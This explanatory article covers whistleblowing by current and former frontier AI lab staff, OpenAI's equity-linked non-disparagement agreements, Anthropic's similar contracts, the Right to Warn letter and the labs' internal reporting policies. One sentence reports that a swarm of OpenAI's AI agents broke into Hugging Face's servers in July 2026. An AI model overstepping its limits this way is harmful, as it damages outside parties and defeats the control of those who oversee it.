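# Whistleblowing and Former-Employee Disclosures About AI Company Safety Practices

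## What former AI lab staff disclose, and by which routes

Whistleblowing in the AI industry concerns a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These companies largely decide for themselves how to test a model, when to release it and what to tell the public. Their employees see much of this firsthand, and some have spoken about it.

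In April 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, published 22 cases from AI and other large technology companies. In these cases, staff had disclosed that OpenAI cut its safety tests from months to days, that a Meta policy permitted chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and that xAI had two or three people working on safety for most of 2025. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side, so the collection shows what people allege but only sometimes establishes what happened.

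### What counts as whistleblowing

Most researchers start from the definition in Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). There, a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to a person or body that may be able to act. People whose job is to report problems, such as auditors, also count. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and so has to turn to somebody else. The definition also covers legal practices that are immoral or illegitimate, which matters a great deal for AI.

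Other scholars define whistleblowing more narrowly, and some count only complaints made outside the organisation. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) requires that the speaker act mainly in the public interest and suffer for it. The motive requirement seems a mistake, because people would have to establish the speaker's motives before deciding whether a disclosure counts as whistleblowing, and motives are usually mixed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of its cases and a grudge in at least a third.

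Leaking, the unauthorised release of private information, is easy to confuse with whistleblowing. Somebody who sends a reporter the launch date of a new product has leaked but has accused nobody of wrongdoing, while an employee who sends the minutes of a meeting at which managers waived a safety test has both leaked and blown the whistle.

A resignation statement explains why someone left. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Such an announcement is a warning, but it is whistleblowing only to the extent that it also discloses something the company did.

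Policy dissent is disagreement with a decision that the company is entitled to make, such as selling to the military. Near and Miceli do not count this as whistleblowing, because they consider a practice legitimate when members and society accept it as the organisation's business. In frontier AI, there is little settled agreement about which practices are acceptable. One researcher may see a fast launch as an ordinary commercial choice, while a colleague thinks it endangers the public. Near and Miceli concede that legitimacy depends on who is judging, so the line between policy dissent and whistleblowing will stay unclear.

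### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Anyone can try a released model, but outsiders cannot see the company's own test results, what went wrong during development, who argued against the launch, how many people work on safety or what the unreleased models can do. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe that most information about developers' practices comes from what the developers chose to release. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they publish. The average was 47% for the risks of their models and 31% for what they do to reduce those risks. The scores are two years old and rest on the developers' own reports, so they are a rough guide at best.

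In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The three write as advocates for whistleblowers, but readers can check the order of events against dated announcements. Incidents like these have a victim outside the company who may notice and complain, unlike a failed safety test or a worrying result from an unreleased model. The public learned in November 2026 of fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic about their internal models through staff who spoke to the news site Axios, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's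 *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

Trade secrecy keeps much of this private. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article first published in 2019, Katyal notes that courts have refused to give criminal defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them, and she proposes whistleblowing as a counterweight. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, but Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, separates trade secrets, which would help a rival copy the system, from confidential information, which is any non-public fact about the company. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders places internal discussions and many details of safety systems in the second, broader category. News that a company skipped a test wouldn't help a rival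 build anything, yet an employee who reveals it may still breach a confidentiality agreement.

### Practices that break no law

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites research in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of frauds, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Whistleblowers may not be as successful in AI. People who report fraud can point to the law against it, but much of what AI staff report is lawful. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous and still break no law.

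Many anti-retaliation statutes protect reports of violations, so they may not cover someone who discloses a practice that breaks no rule. The 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* criticized this gap. A regulator with no rule to enforce may also be unable to act on the report. The speaker must then persuade people that the practice is dangerous, whereas a fraud investigator would need only to show that the fraud took place.

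Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, advise against protecting whistleblowers only when a company has breached its own policy, because the company could then reduce its exposure by writing a weaker policy. They prefer a standard found in federal and Illinois law, under which the speaker must reasonably believe that there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That standard would suit an employee who knows of a skipped bioweapons test, but it fits warnings about models that nobody has built yet less well, since a danger some years away is hard to call specific.

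### Four kinds of claim

A single post may contain a date, a remembered conversation, an accusation about the chief executive's motives and a prediction, and readers tend to believe or reject all of it. It is better to assess each part separately, because different evidence bears on each. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
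| A fact that a document could settle | "The model went on sale on 3 March without the bioweapons test that our policy required." | The policy and the dated launch file, or an admission by the company | A test report dated before 3 March |
| An event the speaker witnessed | "At the May planning meeting the head of product told us to stop testing." | Another person who was in the room, or notes made that day | Contrary accounts from others present, or proof that the speaker was elsewhere |
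| A judgement of motives or culture | "The leadership only cares about beating its rivals." | Nothing conclusively; a run of decisions in which safety lost, or messages giving the reasons, would support it | Nothing conclusively; costly decisions in favour of safety would count against it |
| A forecast | "Within five years one of these models will cause a disaster that kills thousands." | The disaster | Five years without one |

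A fact recorded in a document is hard to verify because the company usually holds the document. Its failure to publish is weak evidence either way, since companies keep harmless files private too. Verifying an event requires a witness who was present. Someone who heard about a meeting from a colleague can confirm only what the colleague said.

Forecasts are the hardest disclosures to check. A forecast without a deadline can never be proved wrong, and neither can a statement that AI "could" cause a disaster. Even a dated forecast that gives an event a 20% chance is not wrong merely because the event doesn't happen. Until the date arrives, a reader can examine only the reasons for the forecast. If those include something the speaker saw inside the lab, such as an alarming test result, somebody can check that part now, because it is a claim about a document or an event.

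Companies' replies also mix checkable claims with judgements of motive. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak wrote that the company told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He witnessed this himself, and whoever told him could confirm or deny it. Balesni wrote that he believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is a judgement of motive, as is OpenAI's answer that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". But OpenAI also said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Documents could largely settle that claim, and Koch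 and his co-authors complain that the company offered no further evidence.

### The routes, and what the speaker gains and risks

Few whistleblowers use only one route. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The sample came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so it would rarely include someone whose manager quietly fixed the problem.

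An employee who raises a concern with a manager keeps the company's secrets inside the company, and the manager can sometimes fix the problem the same day. But the manager also learns who complained, and may be responsible for the decision at issue. A board of directors can overrule the chief executive, but it may know much less than senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) gives this as a reason to supply the board with independent information. An employee who goes to the board can provide such information, but risks antagonising every manager in between.

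Regulators may be able to demand documents, and the law tends to protect reports to them better than public statements. But the person reporting risks waiting a long time without any result. According to figures that Beri and Baker quote, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and pays for useful tips, received about 24,980 tips and complaints in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. An agency may also have no one who can judge a technical claim about AI. Even when a report leads to action, the person who made it can suffer. AIWI credits Lukasz Krupski's safety reports about Tesla with contributing to the recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still out of work when AIWI published his story.

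Unlike a regulator, a legislator can both question a company in public and change the law. Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, lost faith in its official channels and in December 1998 sent a 34-page letter with 600 pages of documents to the president of the Green Party in the European Parliament. De Maria describes how van Buitenen's purpose then merged with the party's. This gave him powerful help, but a whistleblower in his position also gives opponents a reason to treat the evidence as party politics.

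Outside evaluators such as METR can understand a technical claim without a long explanation, and sometimes have access to the model it concerns. But they usually work by agreement with the company and may not be free to publish what they hear. Korbak's account suggests that talking to evaluators can be risky even for staff who do it as part of their job, as he says he did with METR. OpenAI disputes the researchers' version, but other staff who work with evaluators now have reason to wonder what they are allowed to say.

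Journalists offer anonymity, a wide audience and some checking before publication, but the speaker gives up control of the story. AIWI found 16 anonymous disclosures through journalists in the year to early 2026, compared with six named cases over many years. Anonymity is fragile. According to one of the 16 disclosures, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email, and used it to work out which employees had seen the information in a leaked story. In Beri and Baker's sample, four people sought and got anonymity, but two later lost it.

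Social media is the fastest route and lets speakers choose their own wording. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million people. No editor checks such a post or asks the company for its side, and speakers who post under their own names give up anonymity. Legal protection is also limited. Ganz and Koch, who want stronger laws in almost every other respect, call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend it there.

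Many insiders do not know all their options. AIWI says in its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, that it often hears from people who thought they could only turn to a journalist or a lawyer.

### What changes when the speaker has left

Leaving the company closes some of these routes. A former employee has no manager to approach, may have no access to the company's reporting system, and no longer has contact with evaluators through the job. They also can no longer gather evidence from inside the company by looking up a file or checking whether a problem was later fixed. Protection can shrink too, and Ganz and Koch list former employees among the groups that a good law would cover in addition to employees.

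On the other hand, the company can no longer dismiss former employees, deny them a promotion or move them to worse work. Foreign staff who have already found another sponsor do not risk losing their visas over a disclosure. Former staff can also speak publicly without facing the same colleagues the next morning. Nevertheless, at least 77% of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report while still employed. For those who wait until they leave, the freedom they gain depends on what they signed and whether the company still controls shares they have earned.

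## Contracts and equity terms that keep former staff silent

Until May 2024, people who resigned from OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. They also had to keep the terms of that promise secret. Outsiders learned of the arrangement after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

### How the exit papers worked

Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and staff tend to think of vested equity as pay they already own. At OpenAI, equity took the form of units in a holding company. It often made up most of what staff expected to earn, according to Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of the company's documents in May 2024.

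In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told someone who had resigned that anyone with vested units had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep them. A release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, but OpenAI's General Release also made the employee promise not to disparage the company or reveal the agreement's terms. The employee received nothing in exchange except the right to keep units they had already earned.

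The letter allowed 60 days, but the release lapsed after seven. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

Former employees who signed could still lose their equity, because OpenAI was entitled to take it back and recover its legal fees if it could establish a breach. Disputes went to arbitration, so a former employee could not ask a jury to decide whether a critical post had broken the agreement.

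After one person hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI changed its threat, warning him in new papers that he would not be eligible for future "tender events", in which a private company lets people sell their shares. He would have kept his units but might never have been able to sell them. Vox also found that the holding company's founding documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell. The documents also allowed it to cut the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, which would worry a current employee who was thinking of speaking out.

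It is less certain how much the money itself kept people quiet. A former employee who went on to work at METR commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that Adam Scholl co-wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The commenter said it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back equity. They had mainly wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information.

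### Secrets, criticism and the agreement itself

People often call all of these contracts NDAs, short for non-disclosure agreements, but the clauses restrict different things.

OpenAI staff signed an agreement on joining to keep company information confidential. The General Release restated this duty, barring employees from revealing the company's policies, staffing or practices without written consent from the chief operating officer. An engineer who revealed without consent that a safety team had shrunk by half would have breached that duty.

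A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, even criticism based entirely on public information. OpenAI's clause had no end date and applied to disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". In the same paragraph, the employee agreed not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors or prospective staff, so warning a friend who had a job offer from the company might have been a breach.

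OpenAI's release also contained a secrecy clause that let the employee discuss the terms only with close family, a lawyer, an accountant or a tax adviser. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), the Vox article that broke the story, reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The release quoted here is slightly narrower, because it makes only the terms and the amount secret. A signer could perhaps have admitted to signing something, but not to promising to avoid criticism. When a former employee didn't criticize OpenAI, readers could not tell whether that person was satisfied with the company or contractually barred from criticizing it.

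The commenter from METR thought confidentiality was the stronger restraint, because it rules out criticism based on anything a person saw inside the company. That seems right for whistleblowing, which nearly always depends on inside information. A ban on disparagement matters more for former staff whose later jobs involve judging AI companies. Scholl and his co-author counted at least 12 former OpenAI employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations, but did not know which of these people had signed. One commenter objected that people in such jobs usually avoid attacking companies anyway, for fear of looking partisan. That may be true, but governments that take their advice would still want to know about the contract.

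### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reply

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and forecasting. According to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, he told chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He said Altman seemed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and announced it on LessWrong.

Kokotajlo's first posts did not mention the exit papers. In May, a forum user called simeon_c suggested that funders should reward him for refusing to sign, and another user asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo answered that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he had wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was still not completely free to speak because of something he had signed when he joined. He later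 put the equity at about $1.7 million, and press estimates went as high as $2 million. His willingness to give it up may suggest that he was sincere, but it cannot show that his criticisms of OpenAI were correct.

Kokotajlo had never signed the release, so its secrecy clause did not apply to him. People who had signed risked losing their equity if they described the release, which largely explains why the practice stayed hidden for years.

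Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but wrote that the company had never used it and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said that former staff worried about an old agreement could contact him and he would fix it.

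On 22 May, Vox published the documents. OpenAI then announced that it was dropping non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former staff from existing ones, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

### What the documents settled

| Claim | Evidence | Where that leaves the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who refused to sign could lose vested equity | The exit letter, with the signatures of Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, two senior executives | Confirmed |
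| Staff who signed and then criticised OpenAI could also lose it | The disparagement and recovery clauses of the General Release | Confirmed |
| OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity | The company's own statements, with no known case to the contrary | Plausible, but no document proves it |
| Altman did not know about the provision | The holding company's papers of 10 April 2023, which contain similar powers and carry his signature | Doubtful |
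| OpenAI noticed the problem about a month before the story | A leaked message from Kwon | Unsettled, since staff were still pressing people to sign that spring |
| OpenAI released its former staff | The emails it sent them, and later interviews | Largely confirmed |

Altman's signature shows that he approved papers giving OpenAI power over vested equity, but he may not have read them, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers draft. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Kwon can less easily claim ignorance, because he signed a letter that states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. In his leaked message, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and that the delay in catching it was "on me".

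Altman's assurance about cancellation also did not cover sales. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back a unit while still telling a former employee he could not sell his. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. When Vox published, OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people who refused to sign.

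### The release of former staff

AIWI, citing the LessWrong post, reported that over 500 people had been under these agreements and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. The second figure is weak evidence of how many people OpenAI released. One former employee wanted to announce their release but realised that the secrecy clause still applied, and had to ask the company for permission. Others may not have wanted to discuss it.

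Piper, commenting under the LessWrong post, was confident that OpenAI had released most people. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the change all later told her they had been released, and many others confirmed the same. The only people she knew of who signed after 2019 and got no email had mutual agreements. People who signed earlier did not always get an email, but could get a release by asking. Her sample was limited to people willing to talk to a reporter, but it is much better evidence than a count of public posts.

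The wording of the emails varied. In one, OpenAI released the recipient from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. In another, it said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. A promise not to enforce is weaker than a release, and the General Release could be changed only by a document signed by both parties. Still, OpenAI would have struggled to sue anyone after such an email, and the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably have hurt it more than the criticism.

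### Anthropic's agreements

In mid-2024 another LessWrong user alleged that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda confirmed this from his own experience. He had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022. He signed in return for cash, and had no equity for the company to threaten. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. In hindsight, he still thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

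Nanda published the clause, which prohibited either side from making "any disparaging or untrue remark", with exceptions for disclosures that British employment law protects and for reports to the police or a regulator. Another clause required both sides to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement confidential.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but now considered this a mistake. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June 2024. It would not enforce old agreements against people raising safety concerns, but left open whether it would enforce them against people who criticised it on other grounds.

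McCandlish's first statement also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A forum user called this a lie because the agreements they had seen plainly forbade signers from doing so. Nanda's text supports the critic, at least for his own contract. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had used confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

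Anthropic treated departing employees better than OpenAI did, because those who turned down its offer gave up only money they did not already have. But while the agreements lasted, the public could interpret a former Anthropic employee's silence no better than a former OpenAI employee's. After Nanda asked for and received a release, he wrote that he broadly liked Anthropic but worried about its willingness to speed up the race to build more capable models. A person under a gag clause may have little to reveal, but outsiders cannot know that while the clause applies.

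### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published the Right to Warn letter. Six of them did not give their names. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or use vested equity to punish such criticism.
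2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest because the signatories wanted an exception to confidentiality itself, though only as a last resort. Dropping non-disparagement clauses frees former staff to give opinions, but Kokotajlo could already do that and still could not reveal what he had seen. A company could reasonably object that an angry employee may be a poor judge of whether other processes have failed. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed "rigorous debate" and pointed to the company's anonymous hotline, but her published statement did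 not adopt the principles.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. The General Release that Vox published only partly supports this claim. It expressly allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency, but it required them to waive money that might result from an agency's case. This waiver would discourage reporting if it covered the SEC's payments for tips, though the wording leaves it arguable whether it did. The release also left the original confidentiality agreement in force, so a cautious employee would have had to check that contract too.

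Five senators wrote to Altman that month asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action. The lack of disclosure is weak evidence either way, since an agency can close a case without announcing it.

### What a contract cannot forbid

Employees keep some rights no matter what they sign, but most of those rights protect reports to officials. They may not protect a former engineer who posts on X that managers cut a new model's safety testing from two months to five days, if no law set a minimum testing period.

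SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. If the company had assured investors that it tested every model for two months, the engineer could report the discrepancy to the SEC despite the contract. The rule does not cover the engineer's post on X, because it applies only to communication with the SEC.

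The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. A post on X is not made in confidence, so the engineer would get no immunity. The length of a test may not be a trade secret, but the company could still sue for breach of the broader confidentiality agreement.

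The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, which can include appealing to the public. It generally doesn't cover supervisors and managers. Several engineers who jointly posted about dangerous overtime before a launch would have a good argument for protection, but a single engineer writing about risks to the public would have a much weaker one. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering employees covered by the Act a severance agreement with broad gag terms. A later Board can overturn that ruling.

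California comes closest to protecting the post itself. Since 2022, the state has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, whether to officials or to anyone else. A related provision stops parties who settle a harassment or discrimination case from hiding the underlying facts, though they may keep the amount secret. An employee could post about harassment, or about other workplace conduct they had reason to believe was unlawful. The engineer's post would probably not be protected, because shortening a voluntary safety check is not unlawful. Fortune (2024) named New Jersey and Rhode Island as other states that had limited gag clauses in severance agreements or were considering it, especially where civil rights abuses are involved.

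None of these laws clearly protects a public post about a lawful but dangerous practice. The engineer might still be able to challenge the contract under ordinary contract law. A promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that its equity grants had always required a release, but the exit letter describes that requirement as a release of claims, which need not include a promise never to criticise the company. The METR commenter later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Most people with a week to decide and much of their wealth at stake would not have wanted to test that in arbitration.

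### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies need to keep some things secret. A post that explained how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers, and one that described a training method would help rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, lists public safety, intellectual property, legal duties and personal privacy as reasons for withholding parts of its risk reports. Confidentiality can also protect candid debate. Engineers who expect their memos to appear in a newspaper may stop writing down their concerns about a model, which would leave their managers less informed.

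These reasons support keeping particular information confidential, but not banning criticism based on public facts, let alone banning any mention of the ban. The best argument for non-disparagement clauses is that a company that dismisses someone may fear a lawsuit if it gives its side in public, and may prefer to pay for silence on both sides. But a contract could cover the dismissal alone and let both parties acknowledge that the contract exists. Companies can also sue for defamation over damaging falsehoods, as Fortune points out.

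Confidentiality terms can be narrower than those in OpenAI's release. Anthropic plans to let outside reviewers read its risk reports with few or no redactions. The reviewers must protect confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic. Reviewers are easier to trust with such terms than thousands of employees, since Anthropic selects them and they see much less. Still, the arrangement shows that a company can write a contract that protects its secrets without stopping people from discussing its conduct.

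### The terms in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 8 July 2026, rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause the company offers must let people raise such concerns and reveal that the clause exists. This would have ruled out the secrecy in Nanda's agreement. But the policy is voluntary and does not define a safety concern, and its passage on employee agreements does not address confidentiality. Anthropic can also amend the policy, and the February 2026 version dropped an earlier commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable regardless of what rivals did.

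OpenAI made its commitment in May 2024, when it removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. In January 2026 the AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, rated companies on whether they had made clear that such contracts cannot block safety disclosures. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 and that OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A zero means that the company had not publicly disclosed any such protection, so its contracts could still include one, or could be as restrictive as OpenAI's once were.

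Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI abolished the six months new staff had to work before any of their equity vested. New hires can therefore leave early without forfeiting everything. They also have vested equity to lose from the start, so the conditions on keeping and selling it affect them sooner.

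## How concerns are raised inside the labs

A confidentiality agreement does not stop employees from telling their own employer about a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for handling such reports, though Anthropic's rules cover only breaches of its main safety policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published a full policy, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' own descriptions of their procedures.

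### A safety report at OpenAI

Suppose an OpenAI engineer learns that a model is about to go on sale without a test required by the Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the engineer would normally raise this first in the course of work, perhaps at a launch meeting, because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, the engineer can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance runs. The hotline accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can send the reporter questions through it without learning who they are.

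If Compliance classifies the report as an allegation of misconduct, such as a breach of law or company policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. The company then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and settles the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days.

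OpenAI gives an "AI safety concern" a lighter review, which it does not consider a formal investigation. Compliance and subject-matter experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over, but has no deadline for finishing it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts the new deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but they appear only in the policy's passage on misconduct.

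The engineer's report could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct. An investigation would have to find out whether managers skipped the test on purpose, yet Compliance may have to guess the answer before deciding whether to investigate.

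The review can also end without anyone deciding whether the launch is dangerous. If the right managers knew about the missing test and went ahead anyway, Compliance may conclude that they made a legitimate business decision. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since safety researchers often disagree in good faith and a company could hardly release anything if every objection reopened the decision. But the approach works badly when those managers are the problem.

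Compliance can pass the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises them, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy does not require it to. Even the advisory group may be unable to stop a launch, because leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power. The policy also gives the engineer no way to appeal.

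OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a concern in good faith. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief, so someone who makes an honest mistake is still protected. The ban covers dismissal and subtler punishments, such as isolating someone from colleagues. Staff may also report to outside authorities without telling the company. But leaking confidential information to the media counts as misconduct, and OpenAI cited breaches of its rules on sensitive information as grounds for the October 2026 dismissals. AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court unless a statute backs it.

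### Anthropic's narrower channel

At Anthropic, an employee who suspects a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously or by name. One possible recipient is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to develop and release models, so a complaint about a release could go to the person who approved it. To avoid this, Anthropic offers at least one other recipient, an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, who may also be part of management.

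Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and record its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may tell the public. This commitment is stronger than OpenAI's, under which a safety concern reaches the board only if somebody chooses to send it. But Anthropic still decides which reports it has substantiated, and a quarterly update may come too late to affect a launch. Its scaling policy also does not guarantee any feedback to the person who made the report.

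The channel's main weakness is that it does not cover releases that comply with the policy, however dangerous an employee thinks they are. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened earlier pledges to pause development. After such a change, a decision that would once have breached the policy may now comply with it, and staff would lose a ground for reporting it.

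Anthropic employees can also take concerns to an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. In March 2026 the company published a revised reporting policy that lets staff ask informally about a possible breach, which should help people who are unsure whether what they saw broke a rule.

### What the companies have published

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
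|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes, since October 2024; expanded in January 2026 | Partial, since December 2025 | No full policy |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for the company | Staff and, apparently, research partners | xAI: its employees; the others have published no full rules |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | No full public rules |
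| Ban on retaliation | Yes, for good-faith reports | Yes | No full public rules |
| Independence of the investigator | Company teams investigate misconduct after a conflict check; Compliance reviews safety concerns | The company investigates; staff can avoid reporting to the scaling officer | No full public rules |
| Former staff | Only where EU law requires it | The scaling policy mentions only staff | No full public rules |
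| Published outcomes | None known | No regular figures | None known |

Compliance might still answer a former OpenAI engineer in California, but the policy does not guarantee a reply. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, though they keep their legal right to make protected disclosures.

In July 2025 AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign that more than 35 organisations and individuals have signed. It asks companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies, then evidence of how well the procedures work, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often people who report suffer retaliation. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), many employees do not know their company has an internal channel until it is too late.

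Two of the companies have at least partly met the first request, but the campaign deserves only some of the credit. OpenAI had published its policy nine months before the campaign began. AIWI later sent OpenAI a detailed critique, and judged that the 2026 revision at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the critique arrived. Anthropic published its partial policy five months into the campaign. California had passed a law three months earlier requiring large developers to provide an internal channel, so AIWI seems too generous in crediting Anthropic with acting without regulatory pressure.

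Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) had also found no public policy at Google DeepMind. xAI told the institute that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees, according to the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). That is a weak reason, because OpenAI's policy also applies to its own workers and publishing it has caused no obvious harm.

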